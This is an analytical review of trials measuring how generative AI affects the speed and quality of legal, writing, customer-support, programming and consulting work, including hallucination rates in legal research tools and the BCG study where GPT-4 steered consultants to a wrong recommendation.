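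After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed twelve cases, with or without an AI assistant, and had up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant spent 25.9% less time per requirement on average, a 35% gain in output per hour, and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They saved about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half over the seven requirements in a case.

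The assistant helped most when reviewers had to find a fact in many pages. Accuracy in finding the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt rose from 86% to 95%, and the time taken fell by 30%. Tracing who had owned the debt takes more reasoning, and on that task neither the gain in accuracy nor the gain in speed was statistically significant. The trial's most useful general lesson for legal work may be that people can check a quoted passage much faster than they can find it.

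The researchers were testing their own tool, and the students were new to the task. But the students had a checklist and more time than court staff, and they rejected more defective cases. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. An assistant could therefore improve accuracy more in the court than in the trial, but it would probably save less time there, because staff spend only four minutes on a case. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that they would probably have avoided on their own.

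### Whether AI weakens the lawyer's own reasoning

A lawyer who saves time on one memo by letting AI do the reading could lose more time later if they no longer understand the case. Four professors at the University of Minnesota, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, tested this in the fall of 2025 with about 100 second- and third-year law students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a post by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper, describes the experiment's four stages.

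1. Each student played a law firm associate and had up to 75 minutes to write a memo for a partner. The memo had to state the legal rule on restrictions that bind whoever owns an object, using only five supplied sources. A random half of the students used Gemini, and the other half had to work without AI.
2. All students then had ten minutes for six multiple-choice questions, without the sources or AI.
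3. The partner sent a new set of facts, and the students had up to 60 minutes to write a second memo applying the rule to them. Nobody had AI, but everyone could consult their own first memo.
4. Everyone revised the second memo with Gemini in 20 minutes.

In the first stage, the students who used Gemini uploaded the sources, asked for a synthesis, checked it and asked follow-up questions. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, their memos were 50% to 70% better than the other group's, and the students finished faster.

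The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that these students would do worse on the second memo because they had not worked through the sources themselves. Instead, the students who had used Gemini at the start wrote better second memos without it. Schwarcz argued on the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that AI had given the students a better understanding of the rule, which stayed with them. His evidence is that the advantage disappears when the researchers adjust for the quality of the first memo.

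That adjustment fits another explanation equally well. The students had their first memos in front of them while they wrote the second, so the Gemini group may have worked from better notes without understanding the law any better. The multiple-choice questions test understanding more directly, but the advantage that Schwarcz describes comes from the second memo. The distinction may not matter much to a law firm on a single case, since lawyers keep their notes, but it matters a great deal for training junior lawyers. Schwarcz, who still bans AI in his first-year classes, said that the experiment cannot show the long-term effects of using it.

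The revision results were also unexpected, with weak drafts tending to improve and strong drafts often getting worse. Schwarcz speculates that the students were tired after nearly three hours, had too little time, and did not notice when Gemini made a precise sentence vaguer.

Part of the pattern could also be regression to the mean. A memo that got a generous mark by luck would tend to score lower the next time, and an unlucky one higher, even if nobody had changed a word. All the students used Gemini, so there was no control group revising without AI to show how much of the decline came from this effect or from hurried editing. The result is a reasonable warning about last-minute AI revision, but it doesn't measure how much harm the AI did.

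### Practicing lawyers and judges

Evidence from working professionals is scarcer, and its quality varies more. In the best-known study, Chien and Kim (2024) gave legal aid workers, who help people unable to afford a lawyer, a month's access to generative AI. According to *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), 90% of them reported higher productivity and 75% intended to go on using the tools. Nielsen and her co-authors put the number of participants at 202 and note that productivity was self-reported. The study covers real legal work, but like a survey, it doesn't establish how much faster anyone worked.

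In October 2026 the MIT economist David Autor and six Google researchers published a three-month randomized trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that independent attorneys scored the drafts without knowing who had used the AI drafting assistant. Access to the assistant raised quality moderately, by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90 days. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 0.34 would move a median lawyer to about the 63rd percentile.

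The patent lawyers' unaided judgment also improved, but mainly among those who were already experienced. With GPT-4, the weakest students gained most. These findings are compatible because the students were graded on work done with the tool, while the lawyers' unaided judgment measured what they had learned from it. Experienced lawyers can tell good suggestions from bad ones and may learn from both.

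Only 91 of the 133 patent lawyers completed the study. If those who found the assistant useless were more likely to quit, the results overstate its benefits. Google sells AI models, so an outside replication would be valuable.

The largest trial took place in Pakistan's trial courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and court rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the control group got only the general course.

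Courts with more judges who had both JudgeGPT and the specific training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases per district a year, or 6.3%. Only some of the judges in each district had JudgeGPT, so the gain for a judge who used it is probably larger. A gain of 30% or 40% is still unlikely, because trial judges also hold hearings, examine witnesses and record evidence, which JudgeGPT doesn't do for them. The judges with JudgeGPT did not report spending more time on research or administration, so longer hours do not seem to explain the extra cases.

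This trial comes closer than any other in law to measuring a productivity gain in real work, because it counts finished cases instead of minutes. The measures of quality are weaker. Appeals fell slightly, but whether a losing party appeals also depends on money and patience. The researchers' measures of judicial writing improved slightly or stayed the same.

Judges who received the specific training used JudgeGPT four times as much as judges who took only the general course. The training also steered them toward improving and summarizing text and away from open-ended legal questions, where answers take longer to check and hallucinations are more likely.

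### Errors in "hallucination-free" research tools

Vendors of legal research tools have claimed to eliminate or nearly eliminate hallucinations. When LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023, it advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that document retrieval had reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw research tool "to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence for its claim.

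In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4 hallucinated more often, so the legal tools' use of retrieval does help. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

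The vendors' claims and the researchers' findings are partly about different things. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement. A vendor can truthfully say that every citation links to a real case even when some answers are hallucinations by this definition. Lexis+ AI, for example, answered a question about abortion law with the standard from *Casey*, a real decision that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Lawyers can check that a case exists in seconds, but to find out that it is no longer good law, or never supported the point, they have to redo some of the research.

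Magesh and colleagues give several reasons why retrieval does not solve the problem in law. Many legal questions have no single document that answers them, because the rule developed over a series of decisions. Retrieval systems usually look for similar wording, and a passage with the right wording may come from the wrong state or decade. Finally, the model has to combine sources that specialists wrote for each other, and it can make mistakes in doing so even when it has found the right ones.

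The 17% to 33% error rate comes from a demanding set of questions. At least one was a trick question that wrongly assumed Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalizing same-sex marriage. Lawyers' everyday questions may produce fewer errors, and the tools may also have improved since the test.

Newer error rates for legal research are hard to find, and the available ones measure different things. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a test in which experienced defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. They found problems in 66% of the answers, even though NotebookLM had a small set of relevant briefs to draw on. Those problems included incomplete answers and a poor grasp of legal nuance as well as hallucinations, so the 66% is not a hallucination rate and does not show that the tools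 have become worse.

A tool's error rate per answer does not translate directly into an error rate in finished work. The students who used Vincent AI ended up with no more hallucinations than those who worked without AI, although Vincent relies on retrieval too. Productivity depends on how long it takes to get the finished work right. If one answer in six is wrong and nothing marks it, the lawyer has to check all six. Halving the error rate makes the finished work safer but doesn't halve the checking. Checking takes less time only when errors are rare enough that a lawyer can responsibly skip some of it, or when the tool makes each check quicker, as the assistant in the Los Angeles study did with its quoted passages.

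### AI tested against lawyers

Some studies compare AI working alone with lawyers. The *Vals Legal AI Report*, from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared several legal products with lawyers on seven tasks. As a group, the products did better than the lawyers on four tasks that involved analyzing documents and extracting information, and equally well on writing chronologies. The lawyers did better on redlining (marking up changes to a contract) and on research in EDGAR, the American database of company filings. CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters assistant, averaged 79.5% on the four tasks it was entered in, more than ten points above the lawyers.

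*Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to professional judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favored the more sympathetic party. The case had a legally correct answer and came with the legal materials, so the experiment tested whether a decision maker applies a known rule. In much of a judge's work, the rule or the facts are uncertain, and a score of 100% would be hard to interpret.

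Models do much worse on longer jobs. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that when Vals AI ran a benchmark Harvey had developed for AI agents on multi-step legal work in October 2026, the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. Work missing only one clause fails, even though a lawyer could finish it in minutes and save hours.

For this reason, none of these scores can be converted into a time saving. One of the researchers in the trial of o1-preview and Vincent AI similarly argues, in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, that the useful comparison is between lawyers who use AI and similar lawyers who do not. The scores do help explain the trial results, though. AI does best when it is given all the relevant material and the question has a definite answer, and most of the exercises in the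 student trials are at least partly of that kind.

### From students' exercises to practice

The table below gives the results of the student trials that measured time. The last column shows the gain if quality stayed the same, so it is too low where AI also improved the work.

| Trial | AI tested | Students | Time saving | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 59 | 11.8% to 32.1% | 13% to 47% |
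| Nielsen and colleagues | Thomson Reuters highlighting model | 206 | 30% | 43% |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | o1-preview and Vincent AI | 127 | 12% to 37% | 14% to 59% |
| Worledge and colleagues | Assistant using GPT-4.1 | 66 | 25.9% | 35% |

The time savings are surprisingly similar across different tools and tasks. A model that predates the chatbots saved about as much time on reading as GPT-4 saved on drafting. This may be because students have to read the assignment, decide what to ask, and check and edit the result whichever tool they use, and a better model shortens these steps only a little. If so, better models would mainly improve the quality of the work. The results from o1-preview and Gemini fit this explanation, but it remains a guess because the assignments differed so much from trial to trial.

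The direction of the effect very probably carries over to practice. Second- and third-year students are close to being junior associates, and Schwarcz notes that firms often give summer associates real work. The trials with patent lawyers and judges also found benefits. The size of the saving is much less certain, and there are reasons to think it could be larger or smaller in practice than in the trials.

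Experienced lawyers could gain more or less from AI than students do. Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to gain more, because they know which follow-up questions to ask and can quickly see that a draft has missed an argument. But even without AI, a lawyer who has drafted the same kind of contract a hundred times is much faster than a student and has a good draft from the last deal to start from, so AI may save that lawyer little time. The student trials can't show which effect is stronger.

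The exercises also left out most of the work that surrounds drafting in a law firm. The students got their facts in writing, whereas lawyers have to extract them from clients and opposing parties. In the Minnesota experiment, the researchers deliberately supplied the five sources because letting students search Westlaw would have taken too long and led each of them to different cases. Legal AI tools make many of their errors in open-ended research, so the trial left out a part of the job where checking would have taken the most time. No supervising partner read the work or took responsibility for it. Partners may need less time to review AI-assisted drafts if the drafts are better organized, or more if they are fluent but sometimes wrong.

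Trials with experienced lawyers could answer many of these questions, but they are expensive. Schwarcz estimates that an experiment like his would need at least 100 attorneys for three hours each. At an assumed rate of $400 an hour, their time alone would cost $120,000, and a study of work that takes days would cost many times that. Few universities can pay this. The patent trial had Google researchers among its authors, and the Pakistani trial tested an assistant that its authors had helped to build.

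## Gains in trials of writing, customer support and programming

Researchers can study writing, customer support and programming more cheaply than law, because the tasks are shorter or employers already count what each worker finishes. The four studies most often cited for large gains come from these fields. They found that AI cut the time for writing tasks by 40% and for a programming exercise by more than half, and raised the output of support agents by 15% and of software developers by 26%. All four tested tools from 2020 to 2023, which are several generations behind current models, so their results are now mostly of historical interest.

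### Short set tasks

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two 20-to-30-minute writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Everyone did the first task without AI. Before the second, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could choose whether to use it. The control group signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had to sign up for a tool.

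On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took about 40% less time. At equal quality, that is a 67% gain in output per hour. Professionals from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and the average grade rose from about 3.8 to 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Noy and Zhang report this as an 18% rise in quality, but the increase of about 0.7 points is a safer measure because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same improvement would be about 26%.

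Most participants left the writing to ChatGPT. A third of the ChatGPT group submitted its first answer unchanged. Those who edited it spent only about three minutes on average, and graders gave their work no better marks than raw ChatGPT output. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how well GPT-3.5 could write a short, generic text than of how well people work with it.

The tasks also required no precise facts and no knowledge of a particular company. In MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy said the speed benefits could be smaller in real work, where people have to check facts and write prompts. Ratings of ChatGPT's usefulness were also lower in real work. Participants gave it 4.4 out of 5 in the experiment, but two weeks later those using it in their jobs gave it 3.66. Noy and Zhang preregistered the experiment and paid for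 it with grants from MIT, the National Science Foundation and Emergent Ventures, a grant program at George Mason University, so no AI vendor funded it.

The best-known figure for programming comes from a still simpler exercise. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested code as the programmer typed, finished 55.8% faster than the control group. According to *Dear Diary* (2024), the report of a later workplace trial of coding tools, 95 professional programmers took part in the spring of 2022, and the Copilot group took 55.8% less time. That is a 126% gain in output per hour. The share of programmers who completed the server did not differ significantly between the groups.

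This experiment had the closest ties to a vendor. One of its four authors worked for Microsoft Research and two for GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sells Copilot. The choice of such a familiar exercise matters at least as much.

### Gains on the job

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied real customer support work, using data mostly from before ChatGPT's release. It followed 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Between the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021, many of them got an assistant, based on an OpenAI GPT model, that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents with the assistant could ignore it and followed only 38% of its suggestions, but they resolved 15% more issues per hour.

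Managers decided which agents got the assistant and when, so this study was not a randomized trial, although articles sometimes list it as one. The researchers compared each agent's change after getting the assistant with the change among agents who did not yet have it. They needed this comparison because the agents who eventually got the assistant had already been resolving 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. The estimated gain was 24% without adjusting for differences between individual agents, and 15% after adjusting for those differences and for experience. The estimate could still be too high if managers favored agents who were about to improve anyway.

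The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 agents, which showed similar gains. The researchers could not find out who had been in the control group, so they compared the 22 agents who had received the assistant with all their other colleagues. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with the randomized control group would have been.

The study also shows that timing individual tasks can understate a gain. The average chat became 8.5% shorter, which by itself would raise output per hour by about 9%. But agents also handled more chats at once, and chats per hour rose by about 15%. Customer satisfaction and the share of issues resolved hardly changed. The three researchers held university posts and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab funded their work, but they depended on the assistant's maker and its client for access.

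The most important evidence on programming comes from three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 or 2023, each company gave a random selection of its developers access to Copilot before the rest. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) estimated that developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant.

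The interval is wide even with thousands of developers because the trials randomized access to Copilot, and many developers who were offered it did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails raised the share to 42.5%. Across Microsoft and Accenture, the offer alone raised pull requests by 4.7%, which was not statistically significant. To estimate the effect of using Copilot, the researchers attributed the whole difference between the groups to the developers who took up the offer. For example, if an offer raises average output by 5% and only the fifth of developers who accept it benefit, their average gain must be 25%. But this calculation also multiplies any chance difference between the groups by five.

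Output also varied greatly from week to week. At Microsoft, developers completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks, so a few busy people could shift the average.

Three other details suggest that 26% may be somewhat high. A before-and-after comparison of developers who started using Copilot, with non-users as the control group, gives a gain of only 6%. This estimate is more precise, but it doesn't rely on random assignment, so selection effects could bias it. Accenture also ran an earlier experiment but abandoned it after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including its results, which are very imprecise, lowers the overall estimate to 21%. Finally, the researchers registered the study only after the experiments had taken place.

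The effect on code quality is unclear. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the submitted changes. At Accenture, the share of successful builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) fell by 17%. Two of the six authors, Jaffe and Peng, work for Microsoft, and Peng was also the lead author of the web server experiment. MIT Sloan reports that the companies designed and ran the field experiments and that the researchers analyzed the data. Microsoft was therefore testing its own product on its own staff, but the effects at the other two companies were in the same direction.

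### Why gains shrink in real work

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that every later study of a broader group of programmers found a smaller gain than the web server experiment. It says the three-company study roughly halved the original figure, but this compares two different measures, a 55.8% cut in time and a 26% rise in output. Measured as output per hour, the gain fell by about four-fifths, from 126% to 26%.

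The table shows the studies' results in the same units. It includes the Google trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, in which engineers with AI were about 21% faster.

| Study | Work | Reported result | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One programming exercise | 55.8% less time | 126% |
| Noy and Zhang | Short writing tasks | 40% less time | 67%, not counting better grades |
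| *How much does AI impact development speed?* | One programming task at Google | About 21% faster | 21% to 27%, depending on the meaning of "faster" |
| Cui and colleagues | Developers' own jobs | 26% more pull requests a week | 26%, if hours stayed the same |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Support agents' own jobs | 15% more issues resolved per hour | 15% |

Part of the drop could arise because writing code fills only part of a developer's week. If Copilot cut the time for 37% of the week's work by 55.8% and saved nothing on the rest, the same work would take 79% as long, and output per hour would rise by 26%. The results of the web server experiment and the field experiments could therefore both be right.

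The Google result suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Google's engineers also did a set exercise, so time in meetings did not reduce the measured gain, but it was far below 126%. The tools, programmers and programming languages differed between the two trials, and any of these could have mattered. The type of exercise is the most likely reason, because a basic web server requires no knowledge of a company's existing code.

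*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pools 16 estimates from 14 studies of productivity, ten of them randomized. Because the studies used different units, such as minutes, pull requests and lines of code, it divides each difference between programmers with and without AI by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. The pooled gain was 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58. This is about as large as the improvement in the patent lawyers' drafts.

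The gain varied widely by setting, from 0.73 in laboratory experiments to 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two estimates were not statistically different from zero. One of the open-source studies is the METR trial in which experienced developers took longer with AI.

These numbers may exaggerate the difference between laboratory and workplace gains, because a gain measured in standard deviations looks smaller when output varies more. Before the Microsoft experiment, developers in the control group completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49. A 26% increase would be 0.22 pull requests, or 0.15 standard deviations, which would count as a very small gain in the meta-analysis even though a manager would consider it large.

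Weak study designs could also inflate the laboratory results. Maier and his co-authors rated all seven laboratory studies, including the web server experiment, as having a high risk of bias. Across all settings, the gain was 0.08 in studies with a lower risk of bias and 0.50 in those with a higher risk, although this difference could be due to chance. The meta-analysis includes too few studies to separate the effect of simple tasks from that of flawed designs, either of which would make laboratory results overstate the gain in practice. The researchers reported no competing interests and were funded by Switzerland's public science foundation.

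### Whether weaker workers gain most

In the customer support study, the least skilled fifth of the agents resolved 36% more issues per hour with the assistant, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing. The best agents also resolved a slightly smaller share of their issues and had slightly less satisfied customers. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The assistant probably helped beginners most because it was trained on past chats marked to show which agents were top performers, so it could pass on methods that the top performers already knew.

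The other early studies found the same pattern with varying strength. In the writing experiment, people with low grades on the first task improved by one to two points with ChatGPT, while those with high grades stayed about the same. A trial with consultants at Boston Consulting Group also found larger improvements among the weaker half. At Microsoft, newer employees raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and longer-serving ones by 8% to 13%. However, the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant.

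All of these studies compared people in similar jobs, whom employers had already selected or who had similar educations. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a wider range of people, 1,174 adults recruited in Argentina in the fall of 2025. About half had little or no education beyond high school, and the others had completed more than half of a post-secondary degree. Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, and had to study several sources and write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly selected group had an AI assistant running on GPT-4.1.

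Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the less educated group improved by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group by 0.834, which narrowed the gap to 0.139. The experiment measured the quality of the replies, not the time they took, so it doesn't show how much output per hour changed.

Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same business problem without AI. The less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and the more educated showed a small gain that could be due to chance. Having used AI therefore did not lower scores, but most of its benefit disappeared once people worked without it. Among those who had used AI, a gap of 0.200 standard deviations between the education groups reappeared. The participants who did best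 on these questions had both used AI heavily and worked hard on the task, though effort was not randomly assigned. The follow-up tested people's understanding of a problem they had worked on a few minutes earlier, so it cannot show whether they would solve the next one better.

Cruces and his co-authors preregistered the experiment. A Canadian development agency and the Inter-American Development Bank supported it, and no AI vendor did.

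An upper limit on grades can make weaker workers appear to gain more than they do. Suppose ChatGPT improves everyone's writing by two points on a scale that stops at 7. A writer who would have earned a 3 gets a 5, but one who would have earned a 6 gets only a 7, so the weaker writer appears to have gained twice as much. This may have affected the grades in the writing experiment, but the average grade with ChatGPT was only 4.5, so the limit probably explains only part of the weaker writers' larger gains. A better explanation is that participants tended to submit ChatGPT's text almost unchanged, and people who hand in much the same text will get much the same grade.

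Measures without an upper limit are a better test of whether weaker workers gain more, and their results are mixed. Weak and strong writers both saved about ten minutes with ChatGPT, and in the GPT-4 trial with law students, fast and slow students saved about the same share of their time. In these trials, weaker workers gained more in grades but not in time saved. In customer support, however, the weakest agents gained far more in issues resolved per hour, a measure with no upper limit that the agents came near, so the pattern there is real. In the Argentine experiment, scores remained spread out among people who used AI, so an upper limit alone cannot explain the smaller gap.

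Some studies contradict the pattern. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned 179 students at Texas A&M University to teach themselves about language models over three days, using either ChatGPT or other resources such as textbooks and videos. ChatGPT raised scores on average, but students with little skill in using AI gained little or even did worse. College grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained. The students rated their own AI skill. Because they were studying language models, practice with chatbots may also have helped more than it would in a subject such as tax law.

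Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business assistant. On average, the assistant had no significant effect on revenue or profits, but businesses that had been doing well gained and those doing badly lost. They also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers, though that study did not assign AI at random.

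The difference may come from how much the user has to decide. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a question that other agents have answered before, and a participant in the writing experiment got a clear assignment that could be pasted into ChatGPT. An entrepreneur has to choose which problem to ask about and judge whether the advice suits the business. People who already do this well are likely to get more out of the assistant. The patent lawyers' results are consistent with this, since the experienced lawyers learned most from their assistant. No trial has yet tested this explanation by giving the same people both kinds of task.

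## When AI assistance lowers quality

In most trials so far, AI made people faster and left their work as good as before or better. The best evidence that it can also make work worse comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them did product development work, which GPT-4 did well, and the others worked on a business case that GPT-4 got wrong. AI improved the product development work but led many consultants to the wrong answer on the case.

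The capability frontier is the boundary between tasks where AI assistance helps and tasks where it does harm. Dell'Acqua and his co-authors call it jagged because it does not follow people's judgments of difficulty. Two tasks that seem equally hard to a consultant can lie on opposite sides. A model that is good at generating business ideas may fail at basic arithmetic, as some did in 2023.

The experiment took place in May and June 2023. The working paper came out that September, and *Organization Science* published the final version in 2026. The participants were volunteers, mostly early in their careers. They first did a similar exercise without AI, then were randomly assigned to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. Their bonuses depended partly on performance but not on speed.

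BCG helped to design the tasks and collected the data, and one co-author, Krayer, works there. Harvard Business School paid for the research. The researchers preregistered the groups and the outcomes they would measure, but not the idea of a jagged frontier or the details of the tasks.

### Product development, where GPT-4 helped

The 385 consultants in this part of the experiment had 90 minutes to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 subtasks included listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, writing a press release and drafting an inspirational memo to employees. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on this kind of work.

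Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, or about 16.5 of the 18 compared with 15 for the control group. The largest possible gain over the control group was 21%. Consultants with GPT-4 also reached the last question 25.1% sooner, which is a 34% gain in output per hour at equal quality. The control group took 84 of the 90 minutes to reach it, so the time limit may have hidden part of the saving.

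Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The average grade was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the prompting overview, so grades were about 32% higher on average with AI. Articles often give the working paper's figure of 40% instead. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, for example, compares a best-case improvement in performance inside the frontier ("as much as 40%") with an average drop outside it (19 percentage points).

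The percentage also depends on the grader. Grades from students of product and industrial design showed an improvement of 37% on the same answers, while GPT-4's grades showed only 18%. The difference is mostly due to how generously each graded the control group, which averaged 7.1 from GPT-4 and 4.5 from the design students. In points, the three improvements were 1.3, 1.4 and 1.7, so "about one and a half points out of ten" describes the result better than any of the percentages.

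*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that consultants who scored in the bottom half on the first exercise gained 31%, while those in the top half gained 11%. These figures appear to compare each half's scores on the first exercise with its scores on the main one. If so, regression to the mean would have widened the gap between the two gains.

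### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

The other 373 consultants advised a fictional clothing company on whether to invest in its men's, women's or children's brand to increase revenue. They had up to an hour to write the chief executive a note of 500 to 750 words, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed the conclusion, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed. If a consultant gave GPT-4 the instructions, data and interviews without further guidance, it would recommend the wrong brand.

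Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also got the prompting overview. The overall drop for AI users was 19 percentage points, which is given in the article's abstract as "19% less likely" to be correct. In relative terms, AI users were 23% less likely to be right, and the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 16% to 35%.

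Chance alone would not easily produce harm this large. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 4 to 24 points for GPT-4 alone and 14 to 35 points for GPT-4 with the overview. It is less certain that the overview increased the harm, because the difference between the two groups with AI was significant only at the 10% level and could be due to chance.

Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to find the right brand than longer-serving colleagues, after adjusting for whether they had AI. The trial did not include senior managers, who might have been better at noticing GPT-4's mistake.

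### Why the harm would look like a gain

The consultants who used AI were wrong more often, but they worked faster and their notes read better. BCG consultants and business students rated each note's coherence and persuasiveness from 1 to 10 without knowing which brand was right. The table gives the averages that Dell'Acqua and colleagues report, and its last two rows are calculated from those averages.

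| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Time taken | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Coherence of the note | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Right notes per hour | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Right notes minus wrong notes per hour | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

If a survey had asked these consultants the Census Bureau's question about how much longer their work would have taken without AI, accurate answers would have been 7 minutes for those with GPT-4 and 11 minutes for those who also had the overview. These time savings of 18% and 30% would have looked like gains in output per hour of 22% and 44%, so the group with the most wrong answers would have appeared to benefit most.

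A manager who read the notes would probably have agreed with the wrong recommendations written with AI. AI raised the coherence rating by about 1.4 to 1.8 points even among notes that recommended the wrong brand. By that estimate, a wrong note written with AI would score about 7, compared with 6.0 for the average right note written without it. This comparison is rough because only 20 people in the control group got the answer wrong, but it shows that a reader could learn little from the quality of the writing about whether the recommendation was right. Real projects have no answer key, and a client who invested in the wrong brand might find out a year later or never.

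Counting only correct notes leaves out the harm that wrong ones can do. All three groups produced about the same number of correct notes per hour, because the AI users' extra speed made up for their extra mistakes. But this measure counts a wrong note as zero, although it can do damage because the chief executive is going to act on it. If a wrong recommendation does as much damage as a right one does good, the consultants with GPT-4 were 27% less productive than the control group, and those who also had the overview were 58% less productive.

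The brand case also casts some doubt on the product development results. Graders judged the product development work by how creative, analytical, well written and persuasive it was, and AI raised a similar rating on the brand case while making the answers less accurate. A consultant might not have lost any marks for a false statement about the shoe market in a well-written memo. The researchers showed that better spelling and grammar did not explain the higher grades, but they did not check the facts. The risk is smaller than on the brand case because an idea for a shoe is not right or wrong.

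### Over-reliance as the explanation

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that the worker could have recognized as wrong. Dell'Acqua and his co-authors blame it for the drop in correct answers and use the phrase "falling asleep at the wheel", from Dell'Acqua's earlier experiment with recruiters. The Harvard institute's summary states without qualification that over-reliance caused the failure.

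The evidence that consultants relied too much on GPT-4 is good but indirect. About 85% of the control group solved the case. Because consultants were assigned to groups at random, about the same share of the AI users would have solved it without AI, so at least 19 in every 100 AI users went wrong because they had AI. The AI users also finished sooner than the control group, although they could have used the full hour and BCG was not rewarding speed. Those given the prompting overview spent the least time and made the most mistakes, as one would expect if the overview had made them trust GPT-4 more.

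The published article does not measure over-reliance itself, although BCG's platform recorded every prompt and reply. A direct test would compare the brand each consultant recommended with the one GPT-4 had recommended to them, and check whether those who chose the wrong brand had read the interviews. Some may have read GPT-4's summary of the interviews, which left out the crucial detail, and reasoned correctly from it. That is still over-reliance, since they had the original notes, but telling people to think harder about GPT-4's conclusions would not prevent it.

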